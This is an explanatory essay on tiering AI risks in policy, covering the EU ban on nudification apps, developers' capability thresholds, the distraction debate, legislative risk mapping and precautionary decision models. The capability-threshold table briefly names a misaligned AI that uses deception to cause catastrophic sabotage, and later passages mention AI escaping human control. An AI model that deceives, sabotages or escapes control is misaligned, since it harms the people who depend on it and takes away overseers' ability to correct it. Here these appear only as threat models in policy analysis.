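A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its general-purpose generator and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards. If anyone can upload a colleague's photo and get a fake nude with a simple request, the generator is illegal unless the provider adds effective filters. If someone defeats good filters through heavy technical modification, that person has broken the ban, but the provider probably hasn't. The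 ban doesn't cover cartoons or medical uses. It covers a fake nude of a political candidate, but a fake speech by the same candidate only needs a label.

Biased hiring software and apps that make fake nude images of real people both cause immediate harm, yet the same law delayed the rules for hiring software and banned the nudification apps. The timing of the harm therefore doesn't explain the difference. Hiring software has legitimate uses and many customers, and regulators need an agreed way to tell a fair version from an unfair one. Hardly anyone defends nudification apps, so banning them prevents very little useful innovation.

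### Developers' capability thresholds

AI developers have written their own tiers for the most severe risks. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July 2026, has four capability thresholds. The policy addresses catastrophic risk, a term it uses for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss.

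| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve current filters, access controls and security |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses; advise governments on early detection |
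| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access and skill at deception to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible | Report on capabilities, monitoring and the level of risk |
| Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |

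None of the four mentions a year, so a model that reached the second threshold tomorrow would need the same safeguards as one that reached it in 2035.

Crossing a threshold no longer requires Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier rule as a binary trigger that would halt training unless the company could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that rule in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. The policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, a condition that may never hold in a close race.

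Rival frameworks have a similar structure but different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels. A "High" model needed safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needed them during development too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as of September 2025, used "critical capability levels" for each danger. Both frameworks included cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own in Anthropic's table. For biological weapons, OpenAI's two levels resembled Anthropic's, with the lower covering help for novices with known threats and the higher covering help for experts with new ones.

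The companies' thresholds differ more for automated research. OpenAI's "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's threshold required that AI had already helped speed up progress substantially beyond historical rates. Anthropic's can be met before any of that has happened, because it also counts a doubling in the rate of progress that the company expects.

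### Entering a tier on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic used that option. The policy applies when the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the pace seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient in one year, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

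Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so finding them three times as fast takes nine times as much research work. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on about tenfold, though this estimate is very uncertain. The policy therefore measures AI progress itself, since staff could become five times as productive and the threshold might still not be met.

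The evidence was already close to the threshold in the summer. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, while agreeing that they posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. AI progress is so hard to measure that the 0.03 gap between METR's figure and the threshold is far too small to settle the question.

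The determination took about a week. On November 2, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote in its document on the new Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it announced in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

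Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought observed progress had already crossed the threshold. METR had found that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. If Cotra is right, Anthropic chose the correct tier but relied on a forecast when the evidence of progress was already enough.

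Forecasts have a clear advantage over benchmarks for this risk. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for them may put its safeguards in place too late. Anthropic admits in its filing that it failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Forecasts also suit safeguards that take a long time to prepare, such as new security research.

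The drawback is that outsiders can't check these forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or by when. Someone could measure a rate of 1.97 again next year and get 1.6, but no one can show that a forecast with no date was wrong, so it is unclear what would take the company back out of the tier.

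Anthropic had earlier used a third approach when the evidence was unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. This approach works well for a duty that imposes little burden, such as publishing a report, but would be much harder to justify for a duty to halt training.

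### The NIST framework: tiers without duties

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes AI risks as long- or short-term, among other labels. These labels create no duties, because the framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework organises the work into four functions. An employer with a hiring tool would assign responsibility for it (govern), work out whom it affects (map), compare recommendation rates between groups (measure) and decide what to do about the results (manage). One employer might replace the tool if it recommended one group at 90% of another's rate, while a second employer might keep it at 75%. Both could say they had followed the framework, though the second might still lose a discrimination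 case.

When serious harm is imminent or already occurring, or when catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system until they can manage the risk. This use of timing is closer to the immediate tier of the three-row scheme than anything in the AI Act's categories. NIST also treats catastrophic risk as a reason to stop now, however distant the harm may be.

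A voluntary framework avoids some of the EU's difficulties. Nobody has to determine whether a system is legally high-risk, and a company can adapt the advice to a new product without waiting for a standard. But a vendor that finds its tool biased can also ignore the result and keep selling the tool. Unless a contract or law refers to the framework, following it doesn't change the vendor's legal duties.

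## How tiers steer public concern and lawmaking

Lawmakers mostly write rules about dangers that voters, journalists and experts are already discussing. Some researchers and campaigners fear that talk of a distant AI catastrophe draws attention away from harm happening now. Others fear that present harms will keep governments busy until it is too late to prepare for a catastrophe.

### The distraction argument

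People who think that catastrophe distracts from present harm rely on three premises:

1. The public, legislators and funders have limited attention.
2. Present harm and future catastrophe compete for it.
3. Catastrophe tends to win, because human extinction is a more gripping subject than a faulty hiring tool.

The dispute predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, described two factions among AI experts, the "presentists", who wanted to focus on current AI, and the "futurists", who wanted to focus on far more advanced systems. These labels are as ambiguous as "near-term".

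The argument reached a wide audience in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that such talk fuels a race between nations, helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

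The easiest premise to accept is that attention is limited. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearing days, and a newspaper has one front page. It is less certain that extinction and bias compete with each other for that attention. A story about extinction might displace one about bias, but it might also displace one about football, or make an editor want more AI stories of every kind.

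*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) assesses four effects that critics blame on talk of extinction: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering those debates towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, it considers whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down.

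Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do little to prevent loss of control. Much of their evidence consists of single examples. Team member Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

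The best case for the third premise, that catastrophe takes priority over present harm, comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that some funders and philosophers make this result automatic by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake, including people not yet born. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Including another trillion people who might live later raises the figure to about a million, which hardly any programme against present harm can match.

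This is a fair criticism of anyone who sets a whole budget that way, but few governments do. Loi and colleagues also report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on AI alignment, and that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show influence, but to show distraction, one would also need evidence that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms. Work on present harms was still attracting new money after the extinction statement. Five months later, in November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for it.

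*Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price's (2023) direct reply to *Nature*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who want to set extinction aside therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. NASA's managers once aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. The shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold.

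One objection is that this principle could forbid almost anything, because a critic can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but notes that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. That is a good answer to anyone who calls extinction unworthy of discussion, but it doesn't settle how much discussion extinction should get. *Nature*'s editors could accept Price's principle and still think the subject takes up too many hearing days.

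### The reverse worry

The opposite argument is that present harms will crowd out future ones in the same competition for limited attention. Applicants rejected by an AI system can vote, sue and give interviews, while the victims of a future loss of control of AI can't yet. If a safeguard takes nine years to build, a government that always deals with current complaints first may start too late.

Some of the field's best-known scientists hold a version of this view. In May 2024, 25 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned in a paper that existing governance efforts "barely address autonomous systems". Dazed quoted the paper on the eve of an AI summit in Seoul. Price adds that early decisions about a technology can limit later choices, so a delay may do harm beyond the lost time.

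In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Concern about industry probably did more to stop that bill than concern about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues report that Newsom's stated reasons were the burden on the state's AI companies, the threat to innovation, and the bill's failure to cover smaller models that could be just as disruptive. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

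A UK House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee also accepted that it could not rule out catastrophe and that early-warning indicators were lacking. The lack of indicators is a reason to prepare sooner, since governments can't rely on getting a warning first.

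The EU is a counterexample to the reverse worry, that attention to immediate harms crowds out long-term risks. Its duties for models that might escape control already apply, while it has delayed those for hiring software. But missing technical standards explain that delay better than fear of extinction does. In both California and the EU, practical and economic objections seem to have mattered more than competition between immediate and long-term risks.

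### What alarming headlines do to readers

The most direct test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with ordinary readers. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

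The researchers assigned each participant to one of four main groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single theme: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

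The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. A lower adjusted P-value means that chance alone would be less likely to produce such a difference. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
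|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
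| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Existential headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7 percent of the scale's range in Study 1. If anything, the headlines also made readers think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas distraction would have had the opposite effect. Participants in Study 3 generally rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm, and rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

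The 0.42-point drop in Study 2 is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The drop disappeared in Study 3, which was the better test because it was larger and asked each participant about every outcome instead of a random one from each category. Existential headlines may still affect British readers differently, since only Study 2 included any.

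The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms roughly the same, although extinction is worse than biased hiring on almost any view. Many may have given high scores to everything that sounded bad, which would make a real shift in priorities difficult to detect.

In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The word "automatically" is well chosen, because five headlines in one survey can't reproduce years of news coverage. People can become more concerned about two dangers at once, but a committee that spends a day on extinction can't also spend it on hiring software, and a doctoral student who chooses to study loss of control won't spend those years on discrimination.

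*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Records of committee hearings, grants and academic hiring before and after May 2023 would test those effects better than another survey.

### Jobs and children persuade more people than extinction does

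When people have to choose, the evidence also goes against the idea that warnings of catastrophe work best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Respondents therefore had to choose between messages and could not call them all important, as they could on a rating scale. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but 18-to-24-year-olds placed it slightly higher, at fourth of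 six.

The scores are relative, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. Respondents also didn't have to sign a petition or call a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental-health average, and better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, take extinction seriously. They propose campaigning on jobs and children to create public demand for AI rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. This suggests that a single identifiable victim can move the public more than a statement signed by eminent scientists.

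Their plan depends on concern about one tier leading to rules for another, and this could easily fail. Parents angry about chatbots might demand age limits, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control over AI. Concern about jobs may not even lead to job policies. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about employment but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to political action.

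### Which risks lawmakers write about

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University have mapped the risks that appear in AI policy documents. They used AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole collection. The test was small relative to the collection, which has more than 950 documents.

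The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since extended the map to more than 1,000 documents, using the archive as it stood on March 23, 2026. A separate summary of this update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, describes how the team replaced a five-point scale with three grades: no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage. They also changed the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. The model grades each document against the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories, with these results:

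| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

"Governance failure" probably shouldn't rank as high as it does. An earlier version of the analysis, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned against relying on the high rank because the model handled this category poorly. The model still tends to overstate coverage when a document uses governance language, so a bill that mentions "risk management" in passing can count as covering governments' failure to manage AI.

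Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. Of the documents that the model classed as binding law, 43 percent are enacted, 46 percent are defunct and the rest are proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The map is therefore a better guide to what American legislators have tried to do than to companies' legal obligations.

Federal laws show a similar emphasis on security. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from the CSET team that runs the archive, examines 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Security is the most common risk-related subject, followed by reliability and safety, in large part because most of the texts come from annual defence bills. The texts mainly commission studies and support research, and very few set performance requirements for AI systems.

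A more serious limitation is that the archive's compilers leave out laws that don't directly address AI. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of civil rights law, which an American applicant would use to challenge a biased hiring tool. The same rule excludes general competition law and environmental law, the obvious tools against concentrated power and pollution. Some of the apparent neglect of these two risks may therefore result from how the compilers built the archive.

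Even so, coverage does not match expert opinion. Power centralisation is among the least covered risks, but the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave it the fourth-highest expected severity of 24 risks. None of the experts' five most severe risks is among the five most covered. Their weapons and cyberattacks category is distinct from the most-covered security category because it concerns people who use AI to attack others, rather than flaws in AI systems themselves.

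This map gives little support to either side of the distraction dispute. Dangerous capabilities would probably rank near the top if lawmakers had focused on extinction, and discrimination or false information might if they had focused on visible present harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may instead depend on how mature a topic is and whether it matches concepts that regulators already use. That seems plausible, because a legislator who wants to protect privacy can adapt an existing statute, while one who wants to prevent AI from concentrating power has to decide how much power is too much and who should lose it.

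A smaller mapping gives partly opposite results. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* gives alignment and control the highest average coverage score (1.04) and economic and systemic risks the lowest (0.30). Long-term and existential risks score 0.67, almost twice as high as human and societal risks at 0.35. The ranking therefore depends on which documents a researcher picks and how they define the risks, but economic risks are poorly covered in both mappings.

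### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps stop trying to settle which risks matter more and work together on policies that both want. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they can't resolve a disagreement soon but urgently need to act on a shared problem. For example, supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights accepted a common list of rights without accepting a common philosophy.

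One argument from history is that experts have more influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to concrete policy goals, built links with Soviet colleagues and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers split publicly in the early 2000s and missed a chance to shape policy. These are selected cases, and the missile treaty also depended on both governments wanting it, so the examples show that unity can help but not how much.

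Stix and Maas identify four promising areas for agreement: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from opaque manipulation. For example, one person may want to stop deepfakes because they mislead voters this year, and another because a society that can't agree on facts will handle a later catastrophe badly, but both can support the same detection service. The camps' technical work also overlaps. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models.

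The main test of such an agreement is whether it specifies an action. A certification scheme that requires AI products to undergo named safety tests does. It could keep a hiring tool off the market until an outside laboratory had compared its recommendation rates job by job. Someone who worries about loss of control could support the scheme because trained inspectors with the power to refuse a certificate would also be useful for more advanced systems.

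The principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" is too vague to work. People focused on immediate risks and people focused on long-term risks could both endorse it, but the first group would expect bias audits and the second would expect limits on training. A company could claim to comply without doing either.

Stix and Maas warn that even a concrete agreement can be brittle, because it leaves the original dispute unresolved. If the certification laboratory could afford only more bias tests or new tests for deception by advanced models, but not both, the two camps would again compete for its budget and have to argue about the reasons they had set aside.

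## Acting early or waiting: the choice as a decision problem

Legislators usually have to decide on AI rules before anyone knows how much harm the technology will do. Much of the disagreement over whether it is worse to act too early or too late is about a few quantities, such as how permanent the harm would be and how easily a government could repeal the rule.

### Collingridge's dilemma

To stop a technology from doing harm, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that they can rarely do both at once. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, the economy depends on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

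*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why knowledge of a technology's harms comes late. A new technology is still changing, and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their routines. The growth that reveals a harm also makes it harder to remove. When one employer tries a hiring tool on 200 applicants, it can drop the tool easily, but 200 applications may be too few to reveal bias. With records from 156 employers and 4.2 million applications, as in the pymetrics case, researchers can measure the bias job by job. By then, some employers may have let go the recruiters who used to read the applications.

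The dilemma is worse for some AI products than for others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it quickly. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct later, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. An employer could follow this advice by keeping a few human screeners alongside the software. That costs money every year, and if the software turns out to be fair, the employer will have spent it only to guard against a problem that didn't occur.

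### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions, which Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, arranges from weak to strong. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version. It states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, from a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, is stronger. It covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

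Sunstein also reports four versions that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished. The right-hand column applies each to a hiring tool.

| Version | Rule | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation | A regulator may order audits before anyone proves bias |
| Margin of safety | Stay well below the level at which harm appears | Groups' recommendation rates must be within 10 percent of each other, not 20 |
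| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the activity poses no appreciable risk | Vendors must use the best known method of reducing bias |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless it poses no appreciable risk | Nobody may sell the tool until the vendor shows it is fair |

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was close to the strong end. It asked laboratories to use the pause to agree on protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" (quoted in Gans, 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*). No discernible pause followed, according to a 2024 feature in Business & Finance.

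The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that wrongly trusting an AI system could do far more harm than wrongly holding one back. Price, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, compares a hospital with a criminal court. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting as many innocent ones. Each puts the burden of proof on the side whose mistake would be worse. If wrongly trusting an AI system could mean a permanent loss of human control, the developer should have to show that the system is safe. The developer also has the model, the test results and the engineers, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than a regulator. If outsiders had to prove danger instead, a developer could protect itself by not running the tests.

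### Permission until someone shows harm

The opposing rule is that people may build and sell a new technology until someone shows that it does harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this "permissionless innovation". Under this rule, courts can still award damages and regulators can still order a recall.

Its supporters' best argument is that nobody sees the benefits lost when a useful product is delayed or blocked. A patient injured by a new drug can sue the manufacturer and appear on television, but one who dies while regulators are still reviewing a drug that would have helped may never have heard of it. Officials therefore get blamed far more often for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful, so they are likely to restrict too much. The problem is worse with a general-purpose technology because nobody can list its uses in advance. An official who reviewed an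 early language model might have thought of spam but not of a blind person asking it to describe a photograph.

This argument works best when mistakes are small and correctable, and when companies pay for the damage they do. In the economic model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), companies that bear only part of the damage adopt a risky technology too early, and sometimes start with the most dangerous uses. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

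### Why strong precaution can forbid everything

Sunstein accepts weak precaution and calls it a truism, though a useful one when an industry demands certainty before it will agree to any rule. Sunstein objects to the strong version, arguing that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk.

Strict drug testing protects patients from unsafe medicines but also keeps effective ones from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001, US officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five to more than 100 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost could close some local water systems and leave people to dig private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. A strong precautionary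 rule would therefore count against both keeping the old limit and adopting the new one.

Sunstein thinks people consider only some of the risks when they judge a new technology. They feel losses more than missed gains, so a new danger seems worse to them than an old one the technology would have removed. For instance, a ban on hiring software seems cautious only if one forgets that human recruiters discriminate too.

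Supporters of strong precaution could limit it to harms that are both catastrophic and permanent. Banning a hiring tool threatens nobody's survival, so the narrower rule would not forbid the ban. But the rule still leads to paralysis if both options could end in catastrophe. If advanced AI might escape human control but might also help stop an engineered pandemic, the rule forbids both building it and not building it. Someone then has to compare the probabilities, which a burden of proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

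*The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) suggests replacing the principle with a balancing of costs against benefits. Sunstein's earlier article also proposes matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence legal controls. This is sensible for most products, but a scale based on evidence alone does not distinguish temporary harms from permanent ones.

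### A two-period model

A small model can include permanence. Suppose a government must decide whether to permit or restrict a new technology now. After one period, everyone learns whether it is harmful. If it is, the government stops it. The model has six quantities:

- B is the benefit of using the technology now.
- V is the later benefit if it is safe.
- p is the chance that it is harmful.
- H is the size of the harm.
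- u is the share of the harm that nobody can undo.
- s is the chance that a restriction stays in force after it has proved unnecessary.

If the government permits the technology, society gets B now and, if the technology is safe, V later. If it is harmful, society suffers the part of the harm that nobody can repair:

value of permitting = B + (1 − p)·V − p·u·H

If the government restricts it, society gets nothing now and avoids the harm. It gets V later only if the technology is safe and the government lifts the restriction:

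value of restricting = (1 − p)·(1 − s)·V

Restricting is therefore better when

p·u·H > B + (1 − p)·s·V

The left side is the permanent harm that a restriction prevents, on average. The right side is the benefit lost now because of the restriction, plus the later benefit lost if an unnecessary rule stays in force.

In the table, B is 10, V is 100, H is 1,000 and p is 5 percent. The numbers are invented and could stand for billions of dollars.

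| Share of harm that is permanent (u) | Chance an unneeded rule stays (s) | Harm prevented | Cost of restricting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 40 | 19.5 | Restrict |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 40 | 48 | Permit |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 15 | 19.5 | Permit |

When most of the harm is permanent and the government will probably lift an unneeded rule, a short restriction is worthwhile, even though the technology is 95 percent likely to be safe. If the danger is the same but an unneeded rule has a 40 percent chance of staying, the restriction does more harm than good on average. When people can repair 70 percent of the harm, the government can reasonably permit the technology and repair what it can afterwards.

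Officials can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about the rule. With u at 0.8, restricting is better if s is below about 32 percent. An official who expects the legislature to repeal an unnecessary rule promptly will support the rule, while one who has watched temporary rules become permanent will not. An expiry date could satisfy both if it lowered s.

Disagreement about p, the chance of harm, matters too. With u at 0.8, restricting is better once p exceeds about 2.5 percent if s is 0.1, or about 6 percent if s is 0.4. Experts' estimates of p for many AI risks differ by far more than the gap between these thresholds.

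The model treats repairable harm as no loss at all, although repairs take money and victims suffer while they wait. It also allows only two choices, while real governments can require a label, an audit or a limited trial. Its least realistic assumption is that everyone learns the truth after one period, whatever the government does.

### The economics of irreversible choice

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether a government should develop wild land before anyone knows what it is worth in its natural state. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but building can't be undone.

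Suppose a dam is worth 60, and the valley it would flood is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. The valley's average value is 50, so building looks better. But if scientists will know the valley's value in a year, the government can wait and then choose. Half the time it will keep a valley worth 100, and half the time it will build a dam worth 60, for an average of 80. Waiting is better unless a year without the dam loses more than 20. The extra 20 comes from being able to choose after the information arrives, and Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. In a separate paper the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

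In the two-period model, this is an argument for restricting the technology when u is high. But restrictions can also be hard to reverse, because engineers move abroad, investors fund something else, and established companies come to support a rule that keeps out competitors. If s is high, permitting the technology can keep more options open.

Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked in 2000 whether the prospect of better science is a reason to cut back now on something whose damage builds up over time. They found that expecting to know more later can justify either more caution now or less. People who will know more later can adjust then, which makes some risk today more acceptable. But they may also want to keep the damage low in case the news is bad. In a standard class of models, the prospect of better science justifies more caution now only if people's desire to save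 against an uncertain future (which economists call "prudence") is more than twice as strong as their aversion to risk.

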